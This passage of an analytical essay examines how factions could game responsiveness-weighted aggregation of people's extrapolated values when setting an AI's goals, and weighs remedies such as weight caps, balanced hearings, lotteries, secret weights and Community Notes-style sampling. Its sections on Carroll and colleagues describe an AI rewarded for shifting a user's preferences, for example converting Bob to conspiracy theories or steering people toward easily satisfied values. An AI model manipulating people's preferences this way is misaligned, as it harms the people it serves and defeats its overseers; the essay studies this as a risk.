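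He then imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are clever enough to build such an AI and cautious enough to fear getting it wrong. They ask what they would tell an atheist American Jew who was building one. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he would ignore it. But they could tell him to distrust his present opinions, to extrapolate what he would think if he knew more, and to include the whole world, since they can't ask him to include only Muslims. They can accept this advice themselves because they expect that people who learned enough would see that Islam is true. Yudkowsky doesn't expect that, but he would give them the same advice.

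The agreement depends on nobody knowing what the extrapolation will conclude. Arbital compares it to two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither would accept an AI programmed with the other's figure or with a compromise between the two, but they could agree to let the AI work out the answer from the evidence. Agreeing to this is easier before the AI has produced a result.

Yudkowsky sets aside the projects that want to take over the world and the ones that never doubt themselves, asks whether the rest would have anything to fight over, and answers "I honestly don't know". His argument is about the people who choose the rules, and in it he says little about factions that accept the rules and try to change what the public thinks.

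### How the weights could bring the motive back

A rule that gives extra weight to people who respond to reasons doesn't name anybody, so it passes Yudkowsky's test. But a faction can estimate how well its supporters would score before deciding whether to back the rule. Factions would also argue about the details. Four yes-or-no choices, such as whether to test people on one subject or many, would give sixteen possible versions of the rule, and each faction can look for the one that suits it. Yudkowsky calls it gerrymandering when programmers do this with definitions of volition. He would allow them about three tries and thinks they should be extremely reluctant to go through sixteen.

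The weighted average also removes the protection of Yudkowsky's requirement that people's extrapolated wishes largely agree before the AI acts. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone might agree that they don't want an AI to turn them into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, in which case the AI should leave the toppings alone. Under that requirement, a faction would gain little by winning over a few more people on a question like toppings. A weighted average gives a result on every question, however divided people are, and each convert shifts it.

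A complete extrapolation would also leave less reason to have the weights, because everyone's views, not only those of responsive people, would have survived the objections to them. The weights are useful only if the extrapolation is incomplete, and in that case a campaign could still affect the result.

### The hopeful case

The faction in the earlier example showed people only the five studies unfavourable to a new drug. An extrapolation that added the other fifteen would raise a listener's belief that the drug was better to 95%, the same as it would have been without the campaign, so the faction would have wasted its money. Showing people all twenty studies would also have been a waste of money, because the extrapolation would have given them the same information anyway.

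We can measure how far this holds with a carry-over, k, the fraction of a change in someone's starting view that remains after extrapolation. The aggregate then changes by

change = C × k × d

where C is the contestable share and d is how far the campaign moves each open person. In the experiments with debaters, a conversation with an AI moved people by 12.9 points. If a faction has one conversation with each of the twenty open people, and they hold 56% of the weight, the aggregate of their current views rises by 7.2 points. With a carry-over of 10%, the extrapolated aggregate rises by only 0.7 points. With a carry-over of zero it doesn't move, and the weighting has nothing to multiply.

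*On the limits of idealized values* helps explain why the carry-over might be higher for values than for facts. It describes a robot called Clippy whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips!" into a fixed slot, so Clippy could become far better informed without changing what it wants. If a campaign misled Clippy about where to find paperclips, better information would undo the damage. People have no such slot. Their beliefs, values and habits of thought are jumbled together, and anyone extrapolating their values has to infer them from that jumble. If a campaign has rearranged it, there may be no record of the original.

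We can't infer much about the carry-over from the finding that only 14% of AI's effect remained after five to ten months. The participants may simply have forgotten what the AI told them, but an extrapolated person who knew more would presumably forget very little.

### Shifting where reflection begins

Philosophers have long debated a similar idea about individual well-being, that what is good for a person is what they would want for themselves if they were fully informed. *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) calls such theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts. According to a review by Norlin (1995), Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. But becoming fully informed might change what someone cares about, and it isn't obvious why they should then take their informed self's advice.

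In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argues that the approach is unworkable. To say which of many possible lives is best, the informed self needs to know what each one is like. In *Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern summarizes Sobel's objections to having it learn this by living them. If it remembers every life, it knows too much to live the later ones as an ordinary person would. If it forgets each life before starting the next, its judgements at different times may contradict each other. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel as saying that the limitations these accounts remove are part of what makes us value things as we do.

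Gwern replies that Sobel is asking for a judge who never makes a mistake, and that no moral theory can supply one. He also cites a thesis by Stephen Campbell, who would compare lives in pairs and accept a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. Such a ranking seems good enough for one person wondering how to live, but it is less reassuring when factions compete, because they would look for the mistakes that favour them.

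*On the limits of idealized values* describes a novel that contains no false statements or direct errors in logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist might call it brainwashing before reading it and a revelation afterwards. Suppose a second novel has the opposite effect, and that anyone who has read one of them finds the other unconvincing. A faction could then give people the first novel before the snapshot, and they would still be egoists after the extrapolation showed them the second.

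In a case like this, extrapolation can make a campaign *more* effective. Suppose the open people all start with 45% support for faction A's position, and reflection takes anyone below 50% to zero and anyone above it to 100%. One conversation with an AI moves each of them to about 58%, and extrapolation then takes them to 100%. The campaign raises the aggregate by 20 points with equal weights and 56 points with weights of 5. Without extrapolation, the same conversations would have raised it by 2.6 and 7.2 points.

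As a safeguard, Yudkowsky says the AI should leave people's options open when the extrapolation can't predict which way they will go. But once the campaign has moved someone to 58%, the extrapolation can confidently predict that they will end at 100%. The problem would show up only if the extrapolation also covered the views they might have held without the campaign. Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable definitions of volition may lead to different final results, and he doesn't much mind which one we get as long as it is a "Nice Place to Live", but factions would mind a great deal.

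It is also hard to say whether the novel has corrupted its readers. *Against utilitarianism* quotes David Enoch's 2005 argument about why we idealise anything. We check a watch's battery because we want the watch to match the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, a fresh battery couldn't make the watch more accurate. If moral truth is independent of us, at least one of the novels is misleading, and a good extrapolation should correct for it. But if the right values are whatever an extrapolation produces, a faction that has changed the result can claim it has caused no mistake.

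### Changing the behaviour that sets the weights

Correcting people's views doesn't correct their weights. Suppose nobody's view changes under extrapolation and the twenty open people are evenly split, so that A has 46% of the weight. A then coaches ten of its settled supporters for the responsiveness test, teaching them the answers and when to look persuaded. Their weights rise from 1 to 5, and A's share rises to 55%, although nobody has changed their mind about the contested question. More information wouldn't reverse this, because A has misled only the testers. If everyone had equal weight, the coaching wouldn't change A's share.

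The organisers could extrapolate responsiveness too by asking how well each person would respond to reasons if they knew more. Dana, who scored zero because she couldn't judge arguments on an unfamiliar subject, would then do much better, but so would nearly everyone else. If they all learned to recognise good reasons, the rule would give them equal weight.

Stopping the process partway would leave some differences in weight, but the organisers would have to decide which reasons a responsive person ought to accept, and that is part of what they wanted to learn from the extrapolation. Yudkowsky sees a similar circularity in weighting people by wisdom. The extrapolation has to start from what people now consider wise, because it can't start from the judgement they would have if they were wiser.

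### Choosing the arguments inside the extrapolation

No extrapolation could cover every argument, so its designers, or an AI working for them, would have to choose which arguments to include and in what order. Suppose each faction has one good argument, and whichever comes first moves an undecided person 20 points, while the reply moves them back only 10. The person ends at 60% support for A if A's argument comes first, and at 40% if B's does. Changing the order for all twenty open people shifts the aggregate by 4 points if everyone has equal weight, and by 11 if the open people have weights of 5. The effect could be especially strong among people with high weights, since Chong and Druckman found that more deliberate thinkers gave more weight to earlier messages.

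A faction might therefore do better to lobby the designers than to persuade the public. It could also try to persuade whoever checks the result. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the outcome and answer only yes or no. Arbital suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn nothing else about the outcome. Persuading this one person could help a faction more than persuading everyone who responds to reasons.

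The AI that presents the arguments could also distort the result without any faction's help. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study AIs whose objectives include preferences they can influence. In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them and rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later exposure at +100. After three exposures the total is +100, so an AI that maximises Bob's total rating over that period has an incentive to convert him.

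Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table shows what four of them recommend for Bob.

| Whose preferences count | What the AI should do |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Convert him, if it plans at least three steps ahead |
| Bob's at the end | Convert him, even if it plans only one step ahead |
| Bob's at the start | Leave him alone, unless he was already a conspiracy theorist, in which case keep him one |
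| Every version of Bob the AI could bring about, each with a veto | Do nothing |

The third row is the closest to a snapshot. If a faction converted Bob the day before, the AI would keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he later recovered, it would try to convert him back. Carroll and colleagues put coherent extrapolated volition in a separate category, where someone picks one set of preferences as the correct one. They see nothing wrong with this if the choice is good, but they think choosing well is hard in complex settings. Each of the eight objectives can either encourage unwanted influence or make the AI too cautious to be useful.

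An AI that extrapolates people's values could have a new form of Bob's problem. If it were rewarded in training for results that the extrapolated people liked, it could score well by leading them toward values that are easy to satisfy. If it were rewarded for agreement, it could choose whichever order of arguments made people agree. This goes beyond what Carroll and colleagues show, because they model one person at a time. They do think their approach could extend to the combined preferences of a group.

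### What would have to be true of reflection?

Extrapolation would remove the incentive completely only if people reached the same view whatever starting point a campaign gave them and whichever arguments they considered first. The weights would also have to be equal, or depend on something that factions can't change.

Near-agreement may not be enough, because persuasion is so cheap. In the earlier example with 20,000 open people, one AI conversation just before the snapshot was worth $358 to a faction and cost $2.39. It would still be worth more than it cost unless the extrapolation removed more than 99.3% of its effect (98.1% with equal weights). A weaker extrapolation would still limit spending, because paying people $100 each to talk would lose money once the extrapolation removed 72% of the effect.

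If each round of reflection removed half of a campaign's remaining effect, eight rounds would make even the $2.39 conversation a waste of money. But a longer extrapolation also takes people further from anything they can recognise. *On the limits of idealized values* describes "galaxy Joe", a fully informed version of its author with a brain the size of a galaxy. He wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light instead of happy puppies, and he can't explain why to the original Joe, who can't tell whether this is wisdom or a malfunction. People who wouldn't trust galaxy Joe might want to stop the extrapolation early, when more of the campaign's effect would remain.

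## Which rules would weaken the incentive?

Extrapolation might leave much of a campaign's effect in place, so the organisers could also change the rule to make campaigns less effective to begin with. Every such change has drawbacks, and factions would adapt to all of them. Nobody seems to have tried any of these changes with responsiveness weights, so the evidence comes from citizens' assemblies and from a fact-checking system on the social network X. The calculations are new.

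### Capping the weights

A cap sets the largest weight anyone can have. In the hundred-person example, faction A has 32 supporters among the eighty settled people. If it has three times B's resources in a proportional contest, it also wins fifteen of the twenty open people on average. When each open person has weight w, A's position gets more than half of the total weight if

(32 + 15w) / (80 + 20w) > ½

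Multiplying out gives 64 + 30w > 80 + 20w, so w must exceed 1.6. A cap of 1.5 would leave A with 49.5%, compared with 59% when open people have weight 5.

The cap that keeps A below half depends on how the factions compete, which the organisers may not know in advance.

| Contest over the open people | A's share of them | A passes one half if their weight is above |
|---|---|---|
| Equal resources, equally good cases | 50% | Never |
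| Equal resources, A's case better by half | 60% | 4.0 |
| 3 to 1, stronger diminishing returns | 63% | 3.0 |
| 3 to 1, proportional contest | 75% | 1.6 |
| 3 to 1, General Lotto | 83% | 1.2 |
| 9 to 1, proportional contest | 90% | 1.0 |

The second row shows the drawback of a cap, which is that it reduces the value of every convert, whether money or a good argument won them over. If A has the better case and no more money than B, it needs open people to have a weight above 4 for a majority, so a cap of 1.5 would stop it too. A cap of 3 would be worse, since A could still get a majority by outspending B three to one in a proportional contest, but not by having the better case.

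If the aggregate sets a quantity, there is no threshold at one half, so lowering the cap reduces the effect of money gradually. A's gain from having three times B's resources falls from 13.9 points with weights of 5 to 7.1 points with a cap of 1.6.

A faction would adapt by getting more people up to the cap. If the cap is 1.5 and 40% of the settled people still support A, A stays below half when 21 of the hundred people are open but passes half when 22 are. The faction could also coach its settled supporters for the test. In the earlier example, coaching ten of them raised A's share by about 10 points. With a cap of 1.6, the same coaching would raise it by only 3 points, so the cap discourages coaching.

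The organisers could instead cap the open people's combined share of the weight at two-sevenths, the level at which A reaches exactly one half. Each open person's weight would then shrink as more people passed the test. But if more than 28 passed, each would count for less than a dogmatist.

### Giving both sides the same hearing

Open people should split evenly if they hear equally from both factions and the two cases are equally good. The aggregate with weights of 5 then falls from 0.59 to 0.46. If one case is better, it should win over more open people, as the designers wanted. Unlike a cap, equal exposure reduces the effect of money without reducing the effect of a good argument.

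The organisers could hold a hearing at which each faction gets the same time with every open person. But if factions can also campaign outside the hearing, it works like an equal grant to both. Suppose A spends three units on each open person, B spends one, and the hearing is worth G units to each side. In a proportional contest, A's share of the open people is

(3 + G) / (4 + 2G)

To keep A's position below half of the total weight, this share has to be below 58%, so G has to be above 4.25. The hearing would have to give each faction more persuasion than both outside campaigns combined. Holding the hearing just before the snapshot would help, because the effects of earlier AI conversations would have faded, but the factions could still campaign in the final week.

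Citizens' assemblies also face outside campaigning. They bring together ordinary people, usually chosen at random, to hear evidence and make recommendations. According to The Journal's *Lobby groups warned over intensive lobbying of constitutional convention* (2012), some members of Ireland's Constitutional Convention feared that interest groups would bombard them. The chairman, Tom Arnold, welcomed submissions but warned that groups that contacted members too aggressively might lose the chance to address the convention.

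A similar rule could allow a faction into the hearing only if it leaves people alone outside it. This would be easy to announce but hard to enforce against private conversations. A faction might also bombard people while pretending to be its rival, hoping the organisers would exclude the rival.

Another option is to keep campaigners out of the group. According to the Citizens' Assembly's *Selection of members*, a later Irish assembly excluded members of advocacy groups on the topics it would consider, because those groups could make submissions instead. Recruiters asked potential members whether they were, had been or planned to be advocates on any of the issues. A responsiveness rule could count advocates' views without giving them extra weight. But factions would then have a reason to keep their most useful supporters off their membership lists.

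When outside campaigning becomes harder, factions have more reason to fight over what people hear inside. The Journal (2023) reported such a dispute about an Irish assembly on drugs. An advisory group was going to suggest experts and a programme of work. The chair of a cannabis industry lobby group called one adviser's position untenable. He said she was entitled to submit her views, but objected to her advising the assembly.

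Giving participants some influence over experts and the agenda can help counteract undue influence from whoever commissions an assembly, according to the Joint Research Centre's *New report examines risks to the governance of deliberative assemblies*. But participants may not want the work. Junius (2025), in *What about elite manipulation in deliberative mini-publics?*, studied a permanent system of assemblies in the German-speaking part of Belgium. A council of 24 former assembly members formally chooses the experts, but it has always accepted the list that a small team of parliamentary staff draws up.

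One council member told Junius that the council met only once a month and would find it very difficult to notice if the staff manipulated the choice. But the council replaced a facilitator after participants and academic observers complained that he was steering the discussion. Junius's 17 interviews show that ordinary people can catch an obvious problem and still depend heavily on the staff. He was studying openings for capture, so the interviews don't measure how often it happens.

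In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, the political theorist Samuel Bagg proposes a different safeguard, in which openly partisan advocates supply most of the information, as lawyers do in a trial. People then know whose interests each speaker represents, and a facilitator has fewer chances to favour one side while appearing neutral. This suits a question with two clear answers, but an AI could have any of a great many goals. If every registered faction got equal time, A could register three times under different names. Giving equal time to each position instead would require someone to decide which positions were really different.

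Equal time can also distort people's picture of the evidence, as balanced coverage did in the earlier simulations of selective reporting. A hearing might therefore need a fair sample of the evidence as well as advocates for both sides, and the factions would fight over who draws the sample.

### Drawing the weighted group by lot

Bagg sees random selection, or sortition, mainly as a defence against powerful groups. Wealthy interests can influence elections and appointments, but not a fair lottery. Randomly chosen people also have no political career to protect, so an industry can't easily reward them with a job or threaten their reputation. They are also less likely to share the assumptions of the political class. Factions can still offer bribes or make threats, but Bagg thinks these are easier to police.

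The philosopher Peter Stone argues that any selection procedure that lets good reasons influence the choice also lets in bad ones, while a lottery excludes both. A responsiveness test has this problem. It lets the organisers choose people for how well they reason, but it also gives factions a chance to coach supporters or argue about the questions. A lottery removes those opportunities but also ignores how well people reason.

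In the earlier example, a faction that persuaded only the twenty open people raised the aggregate by 27.8 points. If the organisers instead wait until the faction has finished, then give a weight of 5 to twenty people drawn by lot from the whole hundred, the expected rise is only 10 points. That is the same as under equal weights, because everyone had the same chance of getting the extra weight.

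The organisers could restrict the lottery to people who passed the test. But if the winners together hold as much weight as all twenty did before, the faction's expected gain goes back up to 27.8 points, because each open person has a smaller chance of counting but counts for more if chosen. So this lottery reduces the expected gain only if factions can't tell beforehand who will pass.

In the larger version of the example, a faction could afford to talk to all 20,000 open people. If the organisers drew 200 of them and gave those 200 all of the open people's weight, the faction would on average gain as much as before. After the draw, it could concentrate on those 200, and one AI conversation just before the snapshot would be worth about $35,800 to it instead of $358.

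A late draw therefore needs a pool too large for factions to win over in advance and some way of protecting the chosen people afterwards. If the organisers draw the group the day before the snapshot, they can protect it easily, but any persuasion from the previous week will still be fresh. Drawing it months earlier lets most of the effect of earlier persuasion fade, but the organisers then have to keep factions away from the group for months.

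Bagg points out that courts already protect jurors with anonymity, media blackouts and monitoring after the trial. But critics cited by Junius worry that people who never have to win re-election have little to lose by giving in. One assembly member in Belgium thought the other members would balance out a few corrupt ones, but that is less reassuring when a lottery has given a small group more than half of the total weight.

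Bagg would not want such a group to choose an AI's goals in any case. He opposes letting randomly selected citizens write laws, because the task is so open-ended that they would need long training. That training would make them dependent on experts and facilitators, whom powerful interests would try to influence. Shorter training would leave them even more dependent. Choosing goals for a powerful AI seems at least as open-ended as writing laws.

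Bagg prefers to give juries a narrow question, such as whether officials favoured a private interest over a clearly defined public one. Jurors would hear both sides over a few days or weeks, and service would be compulsory so that keen volunteers didn't dominate. A similar jury could decide whether a faction had captured the aggregate, though the organisers would first need a standard for telling capture from ordinary persuasion. The losing faction would probably demand a jury every time. Bagg thinks the most serious danger is that adding another body with a veto would block reform.

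### Testing people on good and bad arguments from both sides

The organisers could also avoid giving extra weight to people who are merely easy to persuade. One way is to use the earlier comparison of Ana and Ben, where the share of bad arguments a person accepts is subtracted from the share of good ones. This gives Ana 0.7 and Ben 0.1. Someone who accepts 90% of arguments regardless of quality scores zero on average, and so does someone who accepts 10%.

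The test should also include arguments for both sides of each question. Suppose Ed accepts nine out of ten good arguments for nuclear power but only one out of ten good arguments against it, and never accepts a bad argument. His average score is 0.5, but if the organisers score each side separately and use the lower score, he gets 0.1.

Chance can restore some of the reward for persuadability. Someone who accepts each argument, good or bad, with a probability of one half has a 13% chance of scoring at least 0.3 on a test with ten good arguments and ten bad ones. A dogmatist, who never changes their mind, always scores zero. A short test would therefore give extra weight to some persuadable people who can't tell good arguments from bad, but not to dogmatists.

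If the person had to reach 0.3 in both directions, the chance would fall to 1.7%. Using forty arguments of each kind instead of ten would reduce it to about 0.5% if the test required one direction and almost zero if it required both. But the longer test in both directions would contain 160 arguments, and people patient enough to finish it might not be typical.

Of the five remedies, only this one can make the weighting work against a faction with bad arguments, as it did when the extra weight went to people like Ana. It does much less against a rich faction with a reasonable case, or one that misleads people by showing them only selected true evidence. It still gives low scores to Carla and Dana, who have good reasons for not changing their minds.

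The organisers still have to decide which arguments are good. Factions would lobby them about this, and might also collect old test questions to train their supporters. A supporter taking the test at home could ask an AI system which arguments to accept, and the score would then measure the AI's judgement. Supervised tests with new questions would prevent some of this but cost much more.

### Keeping the weights secret

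Keeping the weights secret makes it harder for a faction to aim its persuasion at the people with the most weight. In the earlier comparison of published and unpublished weights, secrecy reduced a small campaign's effect by up to about three-quarters. It helps less if the faction has the resources to contact everybody, or can predict well enough who will score well.

Ireland's convention shows why people might object to anonymity. The Irish Times' *Citizens on Constitution body to have anonymity* reports that some of its 66 citizen members had agreed to join only if their identities were kept secret, because they feared lobbying. Similar assemblies in Canada, the Netherlands and Iceland had named their members, and a newspaper in British Columbia printed a photograph of every one. Ken Carty, the British Columbia assembly's academic adviser, argued that members had taken on a public role,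 so the public was entitled to know who they were. He also thought an assembly gained legitimacy when voters could see that its members were people like them.

The Irish plan drew public criticism, and at their first meeting the members agreed to release some details. A later article in The Journal says that the convention published members' names and only a general indication of where they lived. The argument resumed when Ireland set up an assembly to discuss abortion. The Irish Catholic's *Senator rejects calls for ‘closed doors’ Citizens’ Assembly* reports that two politicians wanted to withhold members' identities to protect them from pressure. A senator who had opposed the assembly from the start replied that "transparency is better than secrecy".

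Keeping the weights secret would be harder to defend than keeping members' names secret. Every citizen member of an assembly counts the same, so the public can check the result without knowing who they are. With secret weights the public couldn't do this, and it would be harder to detect an organiser who changed a few scores to favour one side. Independent auditors could check the calculation, but they would become an obvious target for factions.

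The organisers could publish how many people had each weight without naming anyone, then release the full list after the snapshot. That would work well if the rule ran only once, but factions could use the old list to choose their targets if it ran again.

Another difficulty is whether to tell people their own weights. They would have good reason to ask, since a mistake could take away most of their influence. But someone who could prove they had a weight of 5 could sell their support for more. Many countries use secret ballots partly so that voters can't prove to a buyer how they voted. Weights might need similar protection, such as letting people see their own only in a supervised room and giving them no record to take away.

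### How Community Notes has coped with manipulation

X's Community Notes gives some idea of how these safeguards work in practice. Volunteers write short notes to correct or explain misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Other platforms, including Meta's, have adopted similar systems.

The core algorithm treats each rating as a sum:

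predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the average tendency to rate notes as helpful, iᵤ is how generous rater u is, and iₙ is how helpful note n is. The last term measures how well the rater's viewpoint fᵤ matches the note's viewpoint fₙ. If only one political side likes a note, this term accounts for most of its support, and iₙ stays low. If both sides like it, viewpoint can't account for the ratings, so iₙ has to be high. A note normally needs an iₙ above 0.4 to appear.

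Unlike responsiveness weighting, Community Notes gives nobody more influence for changing their mind. A faction also gains little by winning over more of its natural allies, because it needs support from people on the other side, or from accounts that appear to be. Under responsiveness weights, a faction would target anyone heavily weighted who might move, on either side. Community Notes also leaves a note without a final rating when people disagree, and about 88% of notes have never received one either way. In that respect it is closer to Yudkowsky's requirement of broad agreement than to a weighted average.

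Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 people. When about 20% of the raters coordinated against helpful notes with a particular slant, the algorithm suppressed all of those notes and hardly affected others. If the honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

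The algorithm includes a filter that somewhat resembles a responsiveness test. It removes raters when fewer than two-thirds of their ratings match the algorithm's verdicts. In the simulations, the filter worked well against a small number of bad raters. But once about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, even without coordinating, they shifted the verdicts enough to look reliable. The algorithm then published no helpful notes. A responsiveness test would have the same weakness if it scored arguments by what most people thought of them. Using questions with known answers would avoid this, although we might learn little from them about how people reason on contested questions.

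These results depend on how the simulated raters behaved, and they don't show that anyone has done this on X. Truong and colleagues also found that the share of targeted notes the algorithm published fell from about 20% to 1% as the attack succeeded. Such a drop is a possible warning sign, so the organisers of a weighted aggregate could watch for similar sudden changes, such as a simultaneous drop in the weights of many people on one side.

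Manipulation can also get poor notes published. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) used real ratings to calculate how easily a coordinated group could fake agreement between the two sides. Of the notes that scored below the median and already had at least ten ratings, up to 10.7% could be pushed over the threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings. No note that the algorithm had clearly rated as unhelpful could be pushed over with so few. The estimated cost of manipulating one vulnerable note was about $30.

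The figure covers only the core algorithm, and X has other safeguards. One recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters and requires more ratings for any note that then scores too low. This is a little like a cap, since it stops a few very active raters from deciding the result. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes at X's parent company, xAI, so they know the system well but also have an interest in how it looks.

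Selvam and colleagues prefer a defence based on random sampling. X asks some contributors to rate a note, in addition to those who choose to rate it. It then recalculates the note's score using only the ratings it asked for, and withholds the note if the two scores differ too much. An attacker can't choose whom X will ask, and Selvam and colleagues estimate that sampling 1% of raters would require an attacker to control a hundred times as many accounts. X has already introduced a version of this check. Because everyone can still rate any note, the check slows the system less than requiring more ratings would.

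X has kept its system unusually open by publishing the code and the ratings after a 48-hour delay. This helps attackers, but it also helped the researchers find the weakness and design a defence. They argue that X can't make the algorithm much harder to study without giving up some of this openness. Keeping responsiveness weights secret would give factions less information, but fewer outsiders would be able to find mistakes.

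Random sampling could also help the organisers of a responsiveness rule. Suppose they drew 100 of the 20,000 open people by lot before the campaign started, kept the factions away from them, and gave them a balanced hearing. If 75% of the other open people then supported A but the sample split evenly, the 25-point gap would far exceed the sample's margin of error of about 10 points. The organisers could then delay the snapshot and hold a balanced hearing for everyone.

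A large gap wouldn't prove that money had decided the result, since the campaign might have produced good arguments that the hearing left out. Money could also decide the result while leaving only a small gap, if A started its campaign before the draw and persuaded the people in the sample along with everybody else.
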